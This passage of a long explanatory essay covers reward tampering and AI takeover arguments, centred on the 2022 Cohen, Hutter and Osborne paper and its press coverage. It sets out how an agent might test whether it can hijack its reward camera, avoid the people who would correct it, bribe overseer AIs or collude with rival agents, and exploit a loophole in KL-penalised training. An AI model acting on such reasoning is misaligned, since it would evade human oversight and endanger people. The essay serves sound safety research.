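so it judges the whole future by the program it has now, as Dewey's O-maximizer does with its utility function. If the robot edited the program and gave up cleaning, *today's* program would give the ten dirty rooms 0, against 8 for carrying on. It might have liked today's program to be more generous, but that program was already in place before it made its choice, so no action can change it.

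Everitt and colleagues trace the idea back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting machines. The diagrams add conditions, one of which is that the program must be private. If other people or machines could read the program and respond to its contents, the robot might rewrite it to look cooperative.

The diagrams also showed that, as a side effect, an agent may have an incentive to stop anyone from changing its scoring program, because its future self will follow whatever program is in place then. Everitt and colleagues explore this in a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. People want diamonds, but the scoring program initially rewards rocks by mistake. The program gets corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

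| Agent | What it does in the grid world |
| --- | --- |
| Standard reward maximizer | Changes the program to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses the present program and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the editing squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses the present program and ignores later changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intended | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

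The agent that plans for later changes to its goal never cheats, but it still avoids the person who could correct it, so part of the takeover argument applies even without a reward button. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't have this problem. It plans as if it will always have its present goal, so the prospect of correction doesn't affect its calculations. For the same reason, it won't protect its program from accidents.

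*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a separate post about the work by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, explains that the agent needs *query access* to its reward function, which is the ability to find out what reward the current program would give for an imagined future. They ran an experiment modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words around. A standard learner quickly learned to make rocks count instead of diamonds, because there were more rocks. An agent that used the current rule stuck to diamonds. It received less reward but did the intended job much better.

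The need for query access is a serious limitation when the reward comes from a person pressing a button, because there is no program to query. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent without query access. It can learn about its reward function only by seeing it in action, as a person might discover that a film is even better the second time, so it has to predict its rewards from experience. If it learns to predict button presses, it again has a motive to seize the button.

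Like Dewey's O-maximizer, an agent that judges by its present program can still fake the program's input, so the photographs remain a problem. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to base the reward on the robot's entire history, including the moment when it hung the photographs. They point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the job, because the function can reward only that plan. But designers who already knew the plan could program it directly.

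The other remedy, Hibbard's, scores what the agent believes. This requires a scoring program that can read the agent's beliefs correctly. One network might store 90% confidence that a floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for the first network would reward the second for believing that the floor was dirty. Even with a single network, the agent might find beliefs that the program misreads and adopt them.

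Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers can combine these remedies, and that under reasonable assumptions the resulting agent has no motive for either kind of tampering. They prefer this to locking up or encrypting the reward function, because they expect a capable enough agent to get around most defences. But designers would still have to work out how to write a good reward function.

### Russell's distinction between reward and reward signal

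Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the error lies in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. His slide presentation *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) explains that in real problems, the reward comes from the agent's environment, so the agent hijacks whatever generates it. He argues instead that "reward signals are not actual rewards". A signal is a human action that gives the agent information about a true reward the agent can't observe. An agent that understands this has no reason to hijack the signal, because doing so "loses information".

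Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* discusses wireheading and builds the same idea into a general plan for AI. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Pressing a button is one example of that behaviour.

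Suppose the staff give the cleaning robot a button instead of cameras. The robot finds loose papers on the floor and thinks it equally likely that the staff want them filed or left alone. It files one and waits. Say, for illustration, that the staff press the button 90% of the time if they wanted the paper filed and 10% if they didn't. Whether or not they press it, the robot now has a 90% chance of handling the next paper correctly. If it had taken the button and pressed it itself, its chance would still be 50%, because it would have learned nothing, and it would have gained nothing from the presses themselves, because it isn't trying to collect them.

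The same uncertainty can make a robot leave its off switch alone. Russell's slides present this as a theorem. The robot lets people switch it off because they will do so only if that leads to a better outcome by their true objective. Suppose the robot wants to throw away a pile of papers, with a 60% chance that this is helpful (worth 10) and a 40% chance that it is a disaster (worth −20). Going ahead has an expected value of −2, switching itself off is worth 0, and proposing the plan and letting a person decide is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly. So Russell's robot has a reason to keep people in charge, whereas the grid-world agent that ignores later changes is indifferent to correction.

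The robot has less reason to ask if people make mistakes or if it becomes more confident. If the person decides wrongly half the time, asking is worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the person is wrong only 5% of the time but the robot is 99% sure the plan is helpful, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so it doesn't ask. This does little harm if the robot is right to be so sure, but it is dangerous if the robot is confidently wrong. Russell acknowledges that people are hard to learn from, describing them in his slides as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", among other things.

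A robot that values information might also get it in unpleasant ways. Everitt and colleagues analyse designs of this type, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Russell's group in which a person knows the goal and a robot must work it out. They find that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence people's signals is to make them *more* informative. This rules out stealing the button, but the agent might still force people to answer questions.

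They worry mainly about how the agent interprets the signals. The true reward never appears in the agent's data, so the agent can't learn from experience how signals relate to it, and the designers have to specify the relation. The robot with the papers learns nothing from pressing a stolen button, but only because its rule distinguishes its own presses from other people's. If the rule treated every press as approval, the robot could convince itself of whatever it liked, much as Dewey's value learner could under a bad rule for evidence. A rule that assumes people act more or less rationally also won't describe a signal that the robot has corrupted.

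Even without tampering, an agent can do great damage if it slightly misinterprets what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that learn a reward function from people's choices. People often choose something because of what it leads to, and common learning methods can mistake this for wanting the thing itself.

Their simplest example has three states, and it translates easily to the cleaning robot. Filling a bucket gives a reward of −1, and the clean floor that follows gives 20. The floor then takes about 100 steps to get dirty again, during which nothing happens. Suppose the robot has watched people fill buckets and wrongly gives each filling a value of 1. Cleaning whenever possible earns about 0.2 per step by the robot's learned reward, while filling buckets without a break earns 1. Endless bucket-filling earns −1 per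 step by the true reward, which is the worst possible average. The robot has not tampered with its reward signal and has done what Russell asks, except that it slightly misunderstood why people fill buckets.

### Hutter's later view of AIXI

By the time Hutter worked on these designs, his published view had changed. In 2005 he thought that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, at least where no people were involved. In 2012 he called such matters mainly open questions. In a 2016 paper, he and Everitt stated flatly that a sufficiently intelligent chess player driven by reward would realise that it could modify its sensors to report the maximum reward.

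Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this to AIXI by name. They write that nobody can make it solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", and cite Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper in support. They call hijacking the correct behaviour for a reward maximizer, and add that an agent that took over the world and neutralized people could give itself maximal reward for the rest of its life. This is close to the view that Yudkowsky attributed to Hutter in 2012 and that Hutter denied ever having stated, though it doesn't settle what Hutter believed in 2012.

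The same paper proposes a way to keep reward maximization and remove the gain from power instead. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back observations and rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its reward for the episode is fixed, so taking over the world couldn't increase it.

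BoMAI still pursues a plain reward, so it doesn't require a definition of what people want. But like AIXI, it needs far more computation than any machine could perform. Cohen and colleagues also claim only that it becomes indifferent to outside power in the limit, after enough learning. And it can do only work that a person can judge without leaving the room. It might propose a cancer treatment or a research plan, but it couldn't operate a cleaning robot that has to work outside the room.

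## The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne in 2022

Two years after proposing the sealed room, Cohen and Hutter published the peer-reviewed version of the takeover argument with Michael Osborne, with whom Cohen was working on a doctorate at Oxford. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* appeared in AI Magazine in August 2022. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne asked why an agent whose rewards had always been given as intended would start to suspect that it could get more by interfering with them. Earlier versions of the argument had mostly taken that suspicion for granted. Ring and Orseau, for example, stipulated that their agent had become confident that a delusion box existed.

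Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a reward is a message, and that the agent can't tell from the message alone what it refers to. When people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no later observation can prove this wrong. They use six assumptions to argue from this ambiguity to a catastrophe. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying an advanced enough agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

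### The magic box and the camera

The argument starts with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

Cohen explained the reason for the box in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He wanted to assume away the problem of measuring what people care about, to see what problem remained. The reward would still have to reach the agent through a camera or something like it. If people rewarded the agent with economic statistics instead, the figures would have to reach it through cables and computers.

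One of the hosts asked why people couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that an agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions, and that nobody has a convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that does what the sentence means, though he didn't think it was impossible. Language models now follow written instructions, but their developers also train them with rewards, so the question of what the reward refers to applies to them too.

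Once the agent has acted for a while, it can examine its past rewards to infer what determined them. Two hypotheses fit: the *distal model*, on which the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal model*, on which it equals the number the camera detects. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which concerns why a perception of a tree is about the tree and not about the light that reaches the eye.

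As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are identical. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in the two models is

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{proximal})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{distal})} \times \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

Both models predict every honest reward equally well, so the middle fraction is always 1, and no number of honest rewards changes how unsure the agent is about which model is right.

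The agent can test the distal and proximal models with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model. This result was inevitable because the reward does travel through the camera. Cohen said that if the agent never interrupts the channel, the two models are equally correct.

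Reward might also depend on something further along the chain than the camera, such as the number that travels down the wire or the number in a memory cell inside the computer. The agent could test these hypotheses in the same way, and each test would favour the one that places the source of reward closer to the agent.

### Four assumptions that lead to the experiment

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne first assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what scores points and testing its guesses, and then score points in the remaining rounds.

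This fails for narrow tasks, where a fixed habit can do well without any such reasoning. It also fails for an agent that jumps to a conclusion. Suppose a game gives a reward for reaching a star, and during training the star is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. An agent may learn to go right, and keep going right after somebody moves the star. Cohen thinks that this kind of closed-mindedness limits how capable an agent can become, so it offers little protection against the very advanced agents he has in mind. (Alex Turner and others object more broadly that training doesn't make agents pursue reward at all.)

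The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If two hypotheses are about equally plausible, the test between them is easy to run and the agent has a long future, it should find out which is right. Cohen gives a case in which it should not run the test, because it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

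Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent that breaks this assumption, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It judges every plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts, so it avoids experiments that might go badly even when the information would be valuable. One of the hosts wondered whether the assumption was needed, since Cohen had to build the exception on purpose. Cohen thought that normal progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce rational planners, but he knew an exception existed and didn't want to claim that nobody would ever stumble on it.

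The agent must also not have an overwhelming prior bias against the proximal model. Chess programs are safe because they do have this bias. A program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards very simply: it gets one when it wins. In the proximal model, a computer on a planet is simulating a chess game, and reward depends on what the computer records about the result. This model is so much more complicated that a rational chess program would spend no time on it.

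An agent that works in the world, for example by running a business or repairing equipment, already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds very little to what it must represent. Cohen accepts that the answer could differ between two agents, or for the same agent in two settings.

The host who had questioned the planning assumption also suggested teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count. During training, people could hold a sheet in front of the camera a few times and press a cancel button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen pointed out that everything the agent had seen would still fit a slightly different proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody presses the cancel button. But that model is slightly more complicated than the original, while the distal model hasn't changed. Enough such tricks might make the proximal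 model too complicated to take seriously, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate this.

The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two models without giving up much reward. Cohen finds this very likely, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually think of such a test. A chess program can't easily do so, since it would have to find a way of moving pawns that changed its recorded result without winning the game. The assumption can also fail for a myopic agent, one that cares only about the next few rewards, because even a short test uses up much of the time it cares about.

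Cohen later noticed another exception, an agent that knows it will receive no more rewards but still tries to do whatever would have earned them. It can't run the test, because no reward will arrive to reveal the result. Its best plan is to satisfy both models by taping a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, while also making the world as good as possible so that the box displays a high number. This might turn out well for people, but the agent could never correct a mistaken idea of its goal.

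### When the test is worth its cost

An example with invented figures shows how the assumptions about planning, plausibility and cost work together. Suppose the agent has 10,000 steps left. Honest work brings it 0.6 per step, and control of the camera would bring 1. If the proximal model is true and the agent finds this out, it gains 0.4 per step, or 4,000 in total. The test costs it 1 unit of reward. If *p* is its credence in the proximal model, the test is worthwhile when

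$$4{,}000\,p > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.025\%$$

With a credence of 1%, the agent gives up 1 unit of reward for an expected gain of 40, so it runs the test. With a credence of one in a billion, the expected gain is only 0.000004, so it keeps working. An agent with only five steps left could gain at most 2, so it would run the test only if its credence were above 50%.

An agent like AIXI halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. With the same figures, and if only these two models fit the history, the agent runs the test when the proximal program is up to 11 bits longer than the distal one, but ignores the proximal model when the difference is 12 bits or more. Odds of a billion to one correspond to a difference of about 30 bits.

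Each doubling of the agent's horizon makes up for one more bit of extra length in the proximal program. Hutter suggested a horizon of $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles, and an agent that looked that far ahead would run the test even if the proximal program were about 65,000 bits longer. So the chess exception is less secure than it looks, because it depends on more than the simplicity of chess. Either the chess program must also have a limited horizon, or there must be no test it could carry out with chess moves.

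The gain of 4,000 also assumes that the agent would succeed in taking control. If it expected only a one-in-ten chance of success and would lose no reward by trying, the gain would be 400 and the required credence would rise to 0.25%. That is still low, but people usually penalize such attempts, which would raise the required credence further.

### Two assumptions that lead to takeover

After the test, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent can always use more energy to lower the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people who want to interfere will damage the camera.

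The fifth assumption is that a takeover is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reason that nobody has found a theoretical argument to rule one out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover any route that existed. The assumption fails when the agent's actions can't affect enough of the world. Cohen and Hutter's sealed room is meant to limit the agent in this way, and Cohen thinks engineers could probably build a secure one. But text that reaches people outside the room could let the agent affect more of the world, since those people can act on it.

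The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player at any winnable game. The game here is a contest over energy. People want some of it to grow food and will starve if they lose, while the agent wants all of it to fortify its camera.

An agent that isn't much more capable than people wouldn't meet this assumption, and Cohen doubts that it would cause a smaller disaster of the same kind. People would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad, so a moderately capable agent with a long horizon would get more reward by behaving well. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a series of minor takeovers as a warning.

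One of the hosts thought that an agent clever enough to defend its camera against comets could more easily change a line of its own code. Cohen replied that changing the code wouldn't be enough by itself, because no hypothesis that fits the agent's experience predicts maximum reward forever from a computer that people can still unplug.

The agent also would not edit itself into believing the distal model, contrary to the other host's suggestion, because it would be discarding a hypothesis that its observations still supported. If that hypothesis were true, the agent would lose all the extra reward.

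### What was new in the argument

Earlier versions of the argument usually assumed an agent that already wanted the signal, or a measure that people had chosen badly. Yudkowsky's mannequins satisfied a crude test for happiness, and a better test would have excluded them. The magic box can't be improved as a measure, but the agent still ends up fighting over the camera. This is why Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which is often used when an AI finds a loophole in its instructions. The term suggests to him that more careful designers could have avoided the problem, but he thinks it arises because any reward has to arrive through some physical process.

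Cohen also said that past arguments had missed that both models are viable. A host asked whether the distinction between them mattered, suspecting that the real danger was that somebody might interfere, which would worry an agent with any goal. Cohen explained that the distinction matters a great deal to the outcome. An agent convinced of the distal model would try to make the box's number high, and the number is high only when the world is good. It might still seek power to protect the world, but under the terms of the thought experiment the result would be good.

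Cohen's answer depends heavily on the box being magic. With an ordinary measure, such as the number of clean floors in a building, an agent certain of the distal model could still lock people out to keep the floors clean. Cohen gave a more realistic example in which the distal model would restrain the agent. If a person at a computer reports how satisfied they are, and the agent is sure that reward depends on the person's actual satisfaction, it has a reason not to take over, because the person would hate it.

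Everitt and Hutter had already raised the ambiguity in 2016 as a difficulty for one design. The 2022 paper made it the centre of the argument and extended it from rewards to any observation from which an agent learns about its goal.

The paper also connected the ambiguity to a conflict between the agent and people, which Ring and Orseau's model had left out, and listed the assumptions that conflict depends on. A critic can attack one of these assumptions, and a designer can try to build an agent that violates one. Cohen described the argument as moving people's uncertainty about the future into the assumptions.

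Much uncertainty remains, because several of the assumptions are only claims that something is likely. If each of the six had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since an agent capable enough to beat people in a contest is also more likely to think of an experiment it can easily run. The paper's argument is conceptual, and no experiment could yet test its conclusion about agents far more capable than people.

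In a 2024 paper with Bengio and colleagues, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and Hutter wrote that capable reinforcement learners would likely see an incentive to escape oversight and use force to keep control of their reward. They added that this holds only if the agent's actions could bring about such an outcome and several further assumptions from the 2022 paper are met.

### Agents that check one another

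In the interview, Cohen also discussed whether people could use other AI systems to restrain a dangerous one. He first imagined a group of overseers somewhat more capable than people, watching an agent far more capable than the overseers. The overseers are also reward maximizers and would seize their own reward if they could, but they aren't clever enough.

Cohen argued that the advanced agent could make its overseers an offer. If they kept quiet, it would run a program that creates a helper, and the helper would take over the world and give all of them the maximum reward forever. "And why would they turn that down?" he asked. He thought that adding layers, with each agent overseeing a slightly more capable one, would also fail because every layer would accept the offer.

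The overseer has to trust the offer. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step for honest reporting, would earn 1 if the offer were genuine, and would get nothing if the offer were a trick or the takeover failed. It should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the offer is genuine and the takeover will succeed. Overseers that already earn nearly the maximum therefore have little to gain and a lot to lose. Cohen thinks the promise is credible because an agent that controls the world's resources could secure a few more reward channels while taking almost nothing away from its own. But the agent that would have to convince the overseer of this is much cleverer than the overseer and has every reason to lie.

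A host then asked about two equally strong agents, neither of which could defeat the other. Cohen expected them to cooperate and leave people out. Both would benefit from the same defences, such as a system for deflecting comets, and each would lose far less by sharing these than by fighting a war.

The host's last suggestion was to make the two agents enemies by giving one the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen compared this to having two people shoot basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide every time. Sooner or later one player slips and the other scores. For example, if the agents worked mainly by talking to people, one might persuade them that the other meant them harm, and the other would immediately lose its influence.

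The host pointed out that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed, but he didn't picture the rivals as two godlike powers involved in every piece of infrastructure and permanently blocking each other. He admitted that he had no real justification for the basketball image. His case against rivalry is weaker than his case against bribable overseers, because he shows that a balance between rivals could break but doesn't estimate how long it might last.

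### Doubts about the proposed remedies

In their article, Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to design advanced agents that violate at least one of the assumptions. They also suggest that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. The 2022 paper discusses five technical approaches, including myopia, and its authors' biggest concerns about each.

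Inverse reinforcement learning is the approach closest to that of Stuart Russell, whose research group Cohen was about to join. The agent infers people's goal from their actions and pursues it, without receiving a reward. Russell hoped that this would remove the motive to seize the reward signal, but Cohen thinks the ambiguity recurs in another form.

The agent sees people's actions only because a machine records them and passes them on. On the distal model, people acted to bring about things they care about. Their actions also reliably caused records of human-like actions to enter the agent's computer, and on the proximal model that was their purpose. An agent that believed the proximal model would take over the machine to make sure that such records kept arriving. Cohen allows that this model may be less plausible here than in the case of reward. It does seem a strange explanation of everyday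 actions such as doing the dishes, and an agent that understood people well might give it very little weight.

Risk aversion breaks the assumption about rational planning, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has three equally likely hypotheses:

| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
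| Keep working | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Take control of the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The pessimistic agent judges plans by their worst case rather than their average outcome, so it keeps working where an ordinary reward maximizer would take control. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place and learns from the result that the mentor's actions are safe. It asks less often as it learns.

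The main doubt is whether such an agent would be useful enough. If it considers too few hypotheses, it may miss the one that predicts disaster, but if it considers too many, it will rarely try anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves that the agent's performance at least approaches its mentor's. The paper gives one toy example in which the agent does better, but only informal arguments support the broader hope that it will significantly outperform its mentors.

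The agent is also an ideal that no computer could run exactly. Cohen was encouraged by a similar but practical algorithm called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It trains one neural network to maximize reward and another, which predicts the environment, to minimize that reward without contradicting past data too much. They tested it by having it learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could be safe and superhuman.

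An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that, instead of pursuing a goal. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator would do so only if it badly mispredicted how people behave. Cohen told the podcast that ideally everyone would stick with imitation and ignore his other suggestions. He worries that others won't be satisfied with it, since a good imitation of a person is only about as capable as a person.

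Some people doubt that imitation learning is safe. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a system that learns to reproduce them well will probably learn to plan. A planner inside the system might then pursue goals of its own.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments for the opposite view. In one of these, Yudkowsky argues that a part of the system that decides where to direct its attention, with the goal of accurate prediction, could predict better by first gaining control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would need to believe that its choices could affect the outside world before the calculation was finished, even though they had never visibly done so. A much simpler model, in which its choices affect only the calculation, explains its experience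 just as well.

This is the same reasoning for why the chess program is safe, and it has the same limits. It depends on the simpler model being much simpler and on the subsystem having only short-term goals. Cohen and Hutter make the second point, noting that getting the next prediction right is a very short-term goal.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers* to combine the safety of imitation with some of the benefits of maximizing. A quantilizing system takes the range of things a person might do, keeps only the best fraction *q* by expected reward, and picks from those at random. This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the person. If a person would do something terrible with probability $10^{-20}$, a system that picks from the best trillionth would do it with probability at most $10^{-8}$. Cohen thinks such a system would be very useful and unlikely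 to take over the world if it had an *exact* model of the person.

A learned model can't be exact, and the problem arises because a good one reflects its uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor of human actions may give a one-in-a-million chance to an action that no person would take, because its data doesn't rule the action out. A system that picks from the best 1% of predicted actions would take that action at most once in 10,000 tries. But if it picks from the best trillionth, and the action promises more reward than anything else, it can only pick versions of that action. Cohen says such a system is really just optimizing.

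In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues prove a similar result for a common way of training language models, in which developers reward the model but penalize it for drifting too far from a model that predicts human text. This KL penalty measures how much evidence an observer would gain that the trained model, not the predictor, produced the words. If the trained model always does something that has a one-in-a-million chance under the predictor, the penalty is only about 20 bits.

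Their proof uses an ideal predictor that weights programs by length, as AIXI does:

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour correctly so far.
2. Add a few lines that switch it to maximizing reward after some simple event that has never happened yet. Suppose this makes it 50 bits longer (an invented figure).
3. The changed program has made the same predictions as the original, so no past data counts against it. It keeps $2^{-50}$ of the original's weight.
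4. When the event happens, the predictor must therefore give reward maximizing a probability of at least about $2^{-50}$. The agent can switch to it for a total penalty of no more than about 50 bits.

So the agent could wait for something new to happen and then behave as no person ever would, and the penalty wouldn't depend on how long it did so. As with the box and the camera, two explanations fit all past data and differ only in a situation that hasn't come up. Training on more human behaviour helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

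Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, to see if anything like this happens in practice. The predictor tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this, with results that they call bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because the proof also requires that the behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward be simple, and the experiment doesn't establish this for real systems.

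Their solution is an imitation learner, for which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives finite error bounds in a world that never resets, where the learner can't undo a mistake by starting again. The learner gives probability only to actions that it is confident a person might take, and uses the remaining probability to ask for another demonstration. In a new situation it therefore asks for help where an ordinary predictor would spread probability over many actions, so a reward-seeking system built on top of it has no unlikely actions to exploit. The ideal version needs too much computation to run, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have a way to test the proposal in practice.

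## How the press and legislators received the 2022 paper

In September 2022, the month after AI Magazine published the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, Vice's technology site Motherboard covered it under the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". DeepMind objected to being named, although one of the paper's authors was a DeepMind researcher. The headline overstated the paper's conclusion, and other outlets repeated the overstatement with small changes. In January 2023, Cohen and Osborne presented the argument to a committee of the British Parliament. In 2024, Cohen and four co-authors used it in the journal *Science* to support a ban on building certain AI agents.

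### From "likely" to "will"

The paper's conclusion depends on six assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. Cohen kept this qualification on Twitter, where he wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". He called this a much stronger conclusion than any earlier publication had reached. Motherboard therefore had good reason to write an alarming story, but its headline changed "likely" to "will" and left out the conditions, which the story mentioned only in a quotation from Cohen.

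The risk depends heavily on how likely the conditions are to hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 90% if they do. The argument then accounts for a 9% risk if the conditions have a 10% chance of holding, and a 72% risk if they have an 80% chance. The paper argues that catastrophe is likely if the conditions hold. The claim that it "will" happen also requires the conditions to be almost certain to hold, and both probabilities to be close to 100%.

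Motherboard quoted the paper's statement that almost all of its assumptions were "contestable or conceivably avoidable", but described some of them inaccurately. It listed as assumptions that the program might resemble humanity and that the two would compete for resources in a zero-sum game. The paper doesn't assume that the agent resembles people, and it presents the competition as a consequence of the agent's goal. Cohen explained the competition to Motherboard by saying that he would be extremely uncertain about the outcome in a world with infinite resources.

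Motherboard also got the technical background wrong. It stated that the most successful AI models of the day were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, according to a long extract Slashdot posted as *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other, for example one that produces pictures and one that tries to tell them from real photographs. By September 2022 GANs were no longer the leading method even for pictures, and the paper concerns reinforcement learning.

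The mistake matters because a GAN makes the argument seem to be about a program that fools its grader. The argument concerns an agent that plans for reward over a long future, and so has a reason to fortify a camera or disarm the people who might switch it off. A GAN's picture-making network is trained to fool its grader, but it makes no plans and has no future reward to protect, so it has no reason to do either.

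Much of Motherboard's story was about harm that algorithms were already doing. Khadijah Abdurahman, who directs a project at Columbia University and had written about algorithms in the child welfare system, told the site that worrying about extinction by a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God". Cohen said that people should perhaps be more suspicious of the artificial agents they already use, but that they could reach this conclusion without his paper.

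### The dispute over DeepMind's name

The published paper listed Hutter under both DeepMind and the Australian National University. After the story appeared, DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove the company's name. Motherboard reported DeepMind's explanation in a second Vice story, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. A spokesperson said that DeepMind "was not involved in this work", that the listed affiliation was an error and that the authors had requested a correction. The spokesperson added that many DeepMind staff also held university posts and did separate research there. The company declined to say whether it agreed with the paper.

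Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard's policy was to change headlines only for factual errors, so it refused, but it added DeepMind's statement to the original story. It was reasonable to leave the affiliation unchanged, because Hutter's own website introduced him as a senior researcher at DeepMind. A DeepMind researcher had therefore co-authored the paper, even if he worked on it in another job. Under the same policy, however, Motherboard should have corrected the words "Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". Its account of the two requests doesn't mention any complaint about those words.

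Motherboard thought that the company was disowning an embarrassing paper, and compared the case with that of Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher at Google who had co-authored a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models in 2020. By Motherboard's account, Google approved Gebru's paper internally, later demanded that she retract it and remove her name, and then fired her. Gebru responded to the first story about Hutter's paper by tweeting that she had asked Google if she could sign hers with a different affiliation, and "was met with laughter".

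Gebru's tweet suggests a double standard, since Google had refused her the arrangement that DeepMind said Hutter had. The cases are otherwise not very similar. Motherboard reported no attempt to suppress Hutter's paper or punish him, and both Cohen and the company asked for the correction. When Cohen and Hutter wrote about the argument for general readers, the byline gave only Hutter's university post. This fits DeepMind's explanation but doesn't show whether the company would have objected to a milder headline.

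### What other outlets kept

Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, cut the conditions from Cohen's sentence in both the headline and the line below it. The rest of the article, published by the science site IFLScience, is much better. It explains the paper's thought experiment, including the agent's test with a printed number, and places the scenario in a time when AI can beat people at any game as easily as people can beat a chimpanzee.

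*Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, Tangermann's article for the website Futurism, also opens without stating any conditions. Cohen's full sentence comes a little later, and near the end Tangermann introduces a quotation from the paper with the words "If these assumptions hold true". But he never lists any assumptions, so readers couldn't know which ones he meant. He also writes that, according to the researchers, there isn't much anyone can do, though the paper discusses several designs that might avoid the problem.

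BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will 'Likely' Eliminate Humanity* quotes Cohen's sentence in full, including the condition, but then tells readers that the researchers had "tested out" the theory of the paperclip maximizer and that "it still holds". The researchers had not run any tests, and the agent in their paper is meant to maximize its reward rather than paperclips, as Bostrom's does.

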